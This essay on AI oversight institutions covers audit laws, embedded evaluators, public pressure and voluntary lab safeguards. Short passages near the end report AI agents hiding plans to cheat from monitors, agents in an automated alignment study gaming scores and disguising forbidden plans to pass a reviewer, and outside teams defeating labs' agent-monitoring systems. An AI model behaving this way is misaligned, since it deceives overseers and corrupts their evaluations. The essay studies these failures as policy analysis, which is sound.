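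The aircraft's new features included software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing gave it more power over the aircraft and extended it to low-speed flight, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not learn of the extension. The software could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor, as it did in the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019.

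Investigators for the US House of Representatives found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. At least four of the engineers authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 survey that the investigators obtained, 39% of the authorised engineers who responded said they perceived undue pressure from the company.

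The FAA had plausible reasons to delegate. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. American airlines had also had an excellent safety record for years while the FAA relied on manufacturers' engineers. But the agency had delegated so much that it could no longer recognise which work most needed its own attention. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act for it and made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with them.

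### The state audit laws, clause by clause

Illinois is the only state that requires audits of frontier developers. The final text of SB 315 requires each large developer to "annually retain a third party" from January 2028. The developer therefore chooses the auditor, as the Gujarat factories did under the old system. The law also doesn't restrict dismissing an auditor, so a developer unhappy with one report can hire someone else for the next.

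The payment clause lets the developer pay the auditor but forbids it to make any payment depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but not the prospect of next year's contract, which is V in the model. Factories in Gujarat got the readings they wanted without writing a bonus into a contract. Illinois could adopt central payment fairly easily, because large developers must already pay a yearly fee to share the state's costs of administering the law. The state could add the cost of audits to that fee and pay the auditors itself.

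Another clause bars an audit if the auditor or the developer has a "financial interest" in the other. This clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. The text doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether the clause excludes a consultancy that earns far more from selling the developer's products than from auditing the developer.

The access clause lets the auditor see more than the state can. To protect secrets, however, the developer may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials, and may insist that the auditor work on its premises. These precautions are reasonable protection against theft of model weights, but they might leave the auditor with very little evidence to hand over. That would make it hard to re-check an audit later, which the law doesn't provide for in any case.

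The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Publication helps because other experts can criticise an obviously weak audit. But experts reading a redacted report may not notice that the auditor failed to look in the right place. Similarly, Boeing's authorised engineers knew about a problem that the public and the regulator did not.

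Even an honest audit would have less force than it had in Gujarat, because it measures companies against their own standards, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but cannot shut down its model. The law sets no penalty for an auditor that misses or hides a violation, although ordinary fraud law would still apply.

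California chose to regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to prepare criteria by January 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Under the text given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an auditor may accept market rates from the company it assesses, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. The developer can still choose and dismiss its auditor, but the agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misrepresentation in an audit report.

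SB 813 is the closest any American law has come to a regulatory market, but it lacks compulsory customers because it explicitly allows companies to develop and deploy AI without hiring a designated auditor. An audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't settle the case. Legislators had first considered giving certified companies much stronger protection from lawsuits. Without that protection, companies can't gain immunity by hiring a lenient auditor, but they also have less reason to pay for an audit.

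AB 1405 sets rules for auditors whose work checks the controls that companies need to comply with state law. From January 2029, anyone who does such an audit must register with the same agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not:

- audit a system that they materially helped to design or run;
- take on an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence;
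- assign someone who was responsible for the audited subject at the company within the previous 12 months.

The business-relationship clause is broader than the one in Illinois and would be more likely to catch a consultancy with a large sideline. The law also requires auditors to keep their supporting documents for at least ten years, so investigators would have something to check. The agency may investigate after receiving a complaint and can remove an auditor from the register. It doesn't have to examine a random sample of audits, so if both auditor and client are happy with a false report, the agency may never receive a complaint about it. During drafting, legislators also weakened the rule on future jobs. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client until 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars an individual auditor from seeking or accepting a job with the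 client only while taking part in the audit.

The table compares these laws with the arrangements in Gujarat and at Boeing.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Who can dismiss it? | Who re-checks its work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The factory | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | A central fund | Not the factory | Independent engineers, on a random sample |
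| Boeing's authorised engineers | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing; the FAA could withdraw its authority | The FAA, on work it had not delegated |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer | Nobody has the duty |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | Usually the company | The company; the state can end its designation | Procedures due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The company | The company | The company; the state can strike it off | The agency may, after a complaint |

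None of these laws adopts the Gujarat reforms, which may not transfer fully to AI. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but AI auditors have no equally reliable instrument. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, warns that test results may reveal little about a model's behaviour outside the test. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree, and paying them for agreement might only lead them to use the same flawed test. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors, and very few organisations can examine a frontier model.

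These difficulties apply less to the audit that Illinois requires. An auditor can often establish whether a company followed its own written procedure, and a second auditor can check the same documents. Safety institutes could repeat a few audits a year, chosen at random, since they already have specialists and don't need developers' money. Illinois would have to give them access by law, and CAISI or its British counterpart would have to agree. A developer could still choose its own auditor, but the auditor would know that someone competent might repeat its work.

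### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as a partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's". They will be able to watch a model during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. The two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up this kind of evaluation.

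Such access would cover training and internal use, which tests before release can miss. But Anthropic chose Accenture and will pay it directly, and no law stops Anthropic from replacing it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could lose more than its evaluation fee if its report damages Anthropic, so V is large. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for access or reporting and no settled funding system.

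Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which studied the Hugging Face attack, is more independent. By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic has given less freedom to other evaluators, such as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. SecureBio's access covers a narrower subject, and it needs approval to publish.

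METR's *Featured Research* says that METR takes no payment for this kind of work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. It can afford to refuse their money because of its donors. METR's *Updates* puts the commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026 at about $71 million. METR therefore has no fee to lose by displeasing a developer, but it could still lose access, which Anthropic can presumably withdraw whenever it likes. METR might hesitate to publish something that would prevent it from studying the next model. Its financial independence is also hard for others to copy, since donors may not support an evaluator for every developer.

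METR's position has improved a good deal since its early work. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude and described those projects as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under confidentiality agreements. In 2026 it published reviews of several parts of Anthropic's risk reports. METR staff also spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with Redwood, which also found new weaknesses. Letting outsiders find these flaws and publish at least an account of them is better evidence of a company's good faith than the pledge itself.

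OpenAI has been slower to settle its terms. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. The week before, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, an embedded evaluator will learn much less if employees think that talking to it could get them fired. METR's proposal for embedded evaluation asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help only if staff trusted that the interviews would stay private.

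Approval by Boeing's authorised engineers counted as the FAA's, whereas embedded evaluators don't approve anything, so their mistakes can't by themselves put a model on the market. The danger would grow if legislators accepted the evaluators' presence as a reason not to create a regulator. That argument is easier to make because the companies promised an external auditor or evaluator in their voluntary accord with the White House.

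### How long new bodies take

The institutes and evaluators that work by consent started quickly, although people who prefer to rely on existing institutions often object that new ones take years to build. Britain's institute grew out of a task force the government had set up earlier in 2023, and it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, within about seven months of opening. The American institute had its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about nine months after the government announced the institute. METR, an independent non-profit since December 2023, had staff working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's promise, though it already had years of experience with the company.

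The objection is much stronger against auditors with a legal role:

| Body or duty | Starting point | Work or duty begins |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | November 2023 | Tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June 2024 release |
| US institute | November 2023 | Access agreements in August 2024 |
| METR inside Anthropic | Pledge in September 2026 | By mid-October 2026 |
| Illinois audits | Law signed in July 2026 | January 2028 |
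| California's designated auditors | Law signed in September 2026 | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California's register of auditors | Law signed in September 2026 | January 2029 |

The audit laws start slowly partly because legislators wanted to give companies and auditors time to prepare. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the legal duty begins. A trial could provide useful experience in 2027, but the developer would not have to publish the result.

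Existing institutions have not been quicker than new ones. Europe's first AI standard, for example, took almost three and a half years. But new bodies have mostly been fast where companies could refuse them or set their terms. Illinois will have its first compulsory audits a year before California requires auditors to register, and the Illinois auditors will depend on the developers for their next contract.

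## Public pressure: campaigns, employees and voters

No state audit duty for AI begins before 2028. Legislators could bring the dates forward, or pay the auditors from public funds, if they thought voters would reward them. Voters can make AI one of the issues that decide elections, and residents can refuse to let a company build in their town. Employees can refuse certain work or threaten to leave, which matters to a company that depends on scarce engineers.

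### Rain on the Tea Party

Protests tend to be largest where people already agree with them, so a new law after a big rally is weak evidence that the rally caused it. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the weather to get round this problem. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, held rallies in 542 counties that drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people. The study compared counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with dry counties that had a similar chance of rain, population and voting record, so which counties got rain was a matter of luck.

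In November 2010, the share of the population that voted for Republican candidates for the House was 1.04 percentage points higher in the dry counties. The study's figures imply that rain had kept about 0.083% of the population away from the rallies. Dividing the first number by the second gives the extra votes for each extra protester:

1.04 ÷ 0.083 ≈ 12.5

A protester has only one vote, so most of the extra votes came from people who had not attended. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 21. It also assumes that rain affected votes only by reducing attendance, but dry rallies also got more newspaper coverage. The difference between wet and dry counties doesn't depend on that assumption. When Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rainfall on other days between 1980 and 2008, no day produced a combined effect as large.

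Good weather also changed how Congress voted. In 2010, members from dry districts took the conservative side on about one more of the 24 votes that a conservative group used to score them. Democratic members from dry districts were about nine percentage points more likely to retire.

Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked by bringing together local people who then kept organising. Counties where the rallies had dry weather had about 13% more Tea Party organisers the following year, and their 2010 rallies were roughly twice as large as they would otherwise have been. The rallies can't have worked only by revealing opinions that people already held, because politicians can't learn what voters believe from the weather.

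Most protests seem to achieve much less. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, found that protests prompted a lot of online activity but had almost no effect on opinions or votes. The exception was the wave after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. A later version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, covers 14 waves between 2017 and 2022 on subjects such as guns, immigration and the environment. The Tea Party is closer to a best case than a typical one. It had a major party ready to take up its demands and an election to organise for, which may explain the difference.

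### The groups that march against AI

PauseAI, founded in 2023, campaigns internationally to pause the development of frontier AI. Its British branch has marched with Pull the Plug, a newer group that wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion helped start Pull the Plug. The main organiser in San Francisco is Stop the AI Race, led by Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher.

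The one demand of Trazzi's group, quoted in Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), is that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major company credibly does the same. This is a sensible answer to the stag hunt described earlier, because a company that made the promise would never have to stop alone. The company would still need a way to check that its rivals had stopped.

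The groups have also tried more drastic tactics. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began another outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped his strike on medical advice after fainting, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days but did not pause the development of Claude, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*.

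| March | Organisers | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|
| London, summer 2025 | PauseAI | A few dozen |
| London, February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 at its peak |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 |
| San Francisco, 11 July 2026 | Stop the AI Race | Between 200 and 400 |
| London, November 2026 | PauseAI UK | Hundreds |

The range for July comes from Financial Express, which put the crowd at about 400, and Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices*, which put it at just over 200. The attack on Hugging Face began the same day, although nobody outside could have known. The attack does not seem to have turned the marches into a mass movement, because Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* still described a crowd of hundreds four months later.

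Tea Party rallies drew an average of 815 people per county across 542 counties, about twice the higher estimate of 400 marchers in San Francisco. If each of those 400 had the same effect as a Tea Party protester, together they would account for about 5,000 votes. Extra votes in San Francisco would add little, because the city has just elected Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills.

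It is hard to trace any decision to these groups. In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about a collective pause, and he replied "I think so". Stop the AI Race cites his answer on its website, but he did not make the public commitment the group wants. PauseAI UK has had some success recruiting politicians. *Time* reported in August 2025 that 60 British parliamentarians had signed its letter accusing Google of breaking a safety promise. The letter did not lead to a British law on frontier models.

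### Towns that refused data centres

The largest public revolt so far has been against data centres, which house AI chips. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other counts are higher, partly because some cover the whole year. Ballotpedia counted 47 measures decided during 2026, and voters favoured limits in 46 of them (Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026).

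The measures vary a great deal, and some are only advisory. Many ban only data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, and several in Maine stop construction for 180 days. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

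Residents can withhold consent, as they did in Upper Sandusky, a small city in Ohio. Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* includes an account by one of them, Angela Huffman. After a company proposed a $900 million data centre, residents packed public meetings and questioned officials until the company withdrew its zoning request. They then tried to put a 25-megawatt limit on the ballot. Officials first told them they needed 155 valid signatures, but the city's charter required 212, and they had 192. They collected more in the last hours before the deadline and finished with 229. More than 76% of voters backed the limit.

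Elsewhere in Ohio, 78% of Sunbury voters backed a similar limit that would block a $2 billion site Amazon plans to build. Companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 nationwide, according to a campaign group cited in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and still lost nearly everywhere.

These results are compatible with Stigler's theory that concentrated gains usually beat dispersed losses, because the losses from a data centre are concentrated too, falling on the people who live nearby. Those people have a reason to collect signatures, and a town is small enough for a few dozen of them to decide whether a limit reaches the ballot. The risk from a frontier model is spread over everyone, so nobody has as specific a reason to oppose it as a data centre's neighbours do.

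The limits will probably do little to slow frontier AI. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, so a 25-megawatt site could run about 18,000 of them, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over five months. A developer that wants to finish sooner can build a larger site in another state. State law also protects many projects that already have approval, and existing data centres may become more valuable if fewer new ones open.

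### What the voters objected to

The widely quoted figure of 56% comes from NBC's exit poll, in which 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor. Reports differ on what the question covered. Crowell & Moring describe it as being about AI and data centres, whereas Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centres. In either case, the figure is weak evidence that voters fear losing control of AI.

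A voter can also easily call an issue a major factor, because they can say the same about many issues at once. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a poll of Wisconsin voters that found strong opposition to data centres but greater concern about the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

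Nazzaro and Frazin also report that 76% of voters in NBC's poll would oppose a new data centre in their community. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, count 265,967 votes on local moratoriums, of which a similar share, 77%, were for restrictions. But that is only about 6,000 votes per measure, and opponents of data centres had often organised the ballot themselves.

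In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres and invited them to explain their views in their own words. Sixty-five per cent opposed having one built in their community, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
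| Distrust of AI or its industry | 13% |
| Cost of electricity and water | 10% |

About one person in eight therefore raised something close to frontier rules. One of them wanted AI to be "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale. Electricity bills came up less often than campaigners' accounts suggest. An organiser in Florida, for example, told Capital B that bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door.

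Opposition to data centres goes together with wider doubts about AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that those voters tended to oppose a local data centre. But the harm they had in mind could have been unemployment or cheating at school. What the winning candidates want to do is a better test of whether the anger extends to frontier developers.

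Some want to go well beyond data centres. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposing local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's senator-elect, has proposed a ban on superintelligence and an independent safety agency. Annie Andrews, who took a Senate seat in South Carolina from the industry-backed Darline Graham, campaigned instead for children's safety online and phone-free schools, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

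Congress has moved faster on electricity than on frontier models. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permit rules and protect customers from the energy costs of data centres. The FRONTIER Act was still held up because its two authors had not agreed. The comparison is imperfect, since the energy bill was introduced before the election and covered much more than AI. But it shows how public pressure could fade without changing developers' safety duties. Legislators can make data centres pay for their own power and tell voters that they have dealt with AI.

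The election may still have weakened a common argument against frontier rules, that regulation would hand China the lead. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that the "beat China" message had not resonated at all in places where the party needed it. If the argument no longer wins votes, a legislator risks less by ignoring it.

### Employees and the July letter

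A frontier company can replace one unhappy engineer, but would struggle if hundreds left for a rival. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI's staff showed even greater power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. In that case, employees overturned a decision by the board responsible for keeping the company faithful to its mission.

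In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of several frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement soon had more than 1,200 signatures.

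The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as well as senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind. With executives among them, the statement was hardly a staff revolt, and nobody threatened to stop work. According to the statement, they asked the government to act, despite their influence over their own companies, because competition gives each company a strong reason not to slow down alone.

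The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes an OpenAI researcher who did not know what form the tools should take, and describes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised the wording because it let people sign without believing that anyone should slow down yet. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that insiders are worried, but weaker evidence that they support any particular rule.

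Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that, in response to the letter, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work and Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement. Meta declined to comment. In September, Amodei and Altman promised to let outside evaluators into their companies, and the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. The letter may have influenced these steps, but the Hugging Face attack could explain both the letter and the steps that followed. Neither step created the tools for pacing that the signatories had asked for.

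An employee who wants to do more than sign a letter can resign over safety, but that means giving up a well-paid job, and the company may replace them with someone less concerned. A joint refusal would be harder to ignore, but organising one is risky when staff fear dismissal for talking to outsiders, as some at OpenAI say they do.

### Objections to relying on the public

Public pressure could turn AI safety into a party cause. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres preferred the local Democratic candidate for the House to the Republican by 48% to 25%. The Tea Party rallies also had a partisan effect, adding Republican votes without measurably changing the Democratic total. Partisan pressure would be a poor model for a safety bill that needs Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature. But opinion on data centres is less divided than the election results suggest,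 since 52% of Republicans in the same survey opposed having one nearby. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had once promised to make his state the centre of AI development, but he stopped new permits for data centres before the election. He lost anyway, so other Republicans may decide to change position earlier.

Another worry is that angry voters will get crude rules. A 25-megawatt limit, for example, treats a site that trains a frontier model the same as one that stores hospital records. Campaigners also want different things. At the London march in February, one musician suggested licensing the legitimate uses of AI, which would do little about a model that escapes during testing. But voters don't have to write the law themselves, just as they didn't write the drug laws of 1938 and 1962. Crude rules are most likely when the public is angry and no good bill is ready.

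Soares's experience with pandemic policy suggests that attention may also fade too soon. The rainfall study offers some hope, because the rallies' effect on voting in Congress was at least as large in 2010 as in the year they were held. But the Tea Party left behind local groups that kept meeting. The campaigns against data centres have built similar groups in dozens of towns, though many of their members may go home once the local project is cancelled. PauseAI's members are more likely to stay interested in frontier models, but there are far fewer of them.

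The most serious objection is that public pressure usually has to work through the same institutions whose weaknesses it was supposed to make up for. A voter can help elect a legislator who supports outside testing, but a regulator still has to recognise a bad test. Pressure can help regulators get the staff and money they lack, since legislators control their budgets, but it can't supply a reliable test for loss of control. Local votes and refusals by employees depend less on the federal government. A town can block a building, though a state legislature may be able to overrule it. Employees can stop work on a dangerous model before any regulator knows it exists, but only if enough of them act together.

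## What developers do without a legal duty

People who expect little from legislatures, regulators or voters often put their hopes in technical safety work. Even without new legislation, researchers can work out how to stop models from deceiving users. But their methods protect people only once a developer builds them into a model that people use, and developers can usually decide for themselves whether to do that.

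### From a paper to a product

Anthropic's filters against "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, are a fairly successful example of a voluntary safeguard. Anthropic's January 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a test of 10,000 such prompts on a version of Claude. The prompts worked 86% of the time on the unprotected model, but 4.4% of the time when additional AI systems screened requests and answers. With screening, the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and needed 23.7% more computation, which would add as much as $237 million a year for a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models.

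Anthropic put filters of this kind on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons. This took only about four months, partly because the researchers worked for the company that would use their results. Outside researchers would first have had to persuade a developer to try the idea. In a post on its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build the filters, and says some other companies now use similar ones.

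A developer that considers only its own interests will adopt a safety measure if

b + f ≥ c

where b is the benefit to its product or reputation, c is the cost in money, delay and lost capability, and f is what it expects to lose in fines, lawsuits or customers if it leaves the measure out. Suppose the company in the example would gain $50 million from customers who prefer a safer model. With a cost of $237 million, it would adopt the filters only if leaving them out would cost it at least $187 million. In January 2026 Anthropic published a version that needed only about 1% more computation. That would cost the company $10 million, so it would adopt the filters even if nobody could punish it for going without. Research can lower c, but raising f is mostly the job of courts, regulators and customers.

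Safety work spreads most easily when it also improves the product. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method became standard across the industry without any law requiring it. Because it also helped make chatbots commercially successful, critics argue that it sped up the AI race as well as making models better behaved.

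Protection against theft of a model's weights spreads less easily because customers can't see it, it slows down the company's own engineers, and much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Keeping a model's written reasoning readable may also mean giving up some performance. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it often learned to hide the plans and kept cheating. They suggested that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax" by forgoing some training that would make the model more capable.

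Technical researchers also depend on developers for computing power, even when their work doesn't depend on a government. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share.

### Automated alignment researchers

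AI systems may soon make some of this research much cheaper. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. It covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery of the user, and obedience to instructions hidden in a document.

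For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another AI system checked the code for rule-breaking, and then the agent trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

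The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 80%, for example, would score 0.5. Each failure had three to five tests, and the study combined their scores with a geometric mean. With two tests, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 give √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, while 0.8 and 0 give 0. An agent therefore couldn't get a high score by doing well on one test and ignoring the others. The study also excluded any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

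The leading method for each failure also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average, and starting them from a human idea made no difference.

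The comparison favours the agents, as the study acknowledges, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips used for training. A human researcher cost $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

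In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues did not check whether such gains survive heavy further training on other tasks, which commercial models normally go through.

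The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, according to the study's monitors. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that the study reported as successes came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

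The study makes technical work look more promising, but that work still depends on developers. The study rejected methods that reduced capability, so it searched for fixes that companies would adopt without being required to. The trial on Opus 4.8 was possible only because Anthropic supplied an unfinished version of its own model. The agents also need a test to optimize for, and there may be no test for the most worrying failures. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only during work that lasts days, so safety research could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

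### Research that helps institutions

Some technical work is useful mainly because it gives institutions tools they lack. A regulator with a legal right to test a model still needs a test that works, and inspectors of an international agreement need ways to check what a data centre is doing. Petri, the tool that Chen and colleagues used to simulate difficult conversations, is free for anyone to use, including government institutes and auditors.

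Better tests would help companies regulate themselves too. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Without a clear result, a company has trouble justifying an expensive precaution to itself, and even more trouble persuading rivals to adopt it or a legislature to require it.

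### The rise and retreat of a safety policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first policy of its kind from a frontier developer. In it, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would adopt a stricter set of safeguards. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, and it defined the first few in detail and left the higher ones for later.

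The company hoped that the policy would force its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, that rivals would copy it, and that such policies would inform future laws. It expected that by the time models became really dangerous, governments would help with precautions no company could manage alone.

The best-known part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was a pledge to pause, meaning that Anthropic would not train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge was never quite absolute. The policy's first version allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global disaster. The second, in October 2024, let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same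 danger thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025.

Several of the hopes came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish frameworks of this kind. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards, including the jailbreak filters, to Claude Opus 4, although no law required this, no disaster had prompted it, and the company wasn't sure the model had crossed the threshold.

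Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. It listed what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies separately from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do, and moved protection of model weights against theft by governments to the second list. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match any rival's more effective protection if the cost was similar. It also added public safety goals, which it called non-binding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

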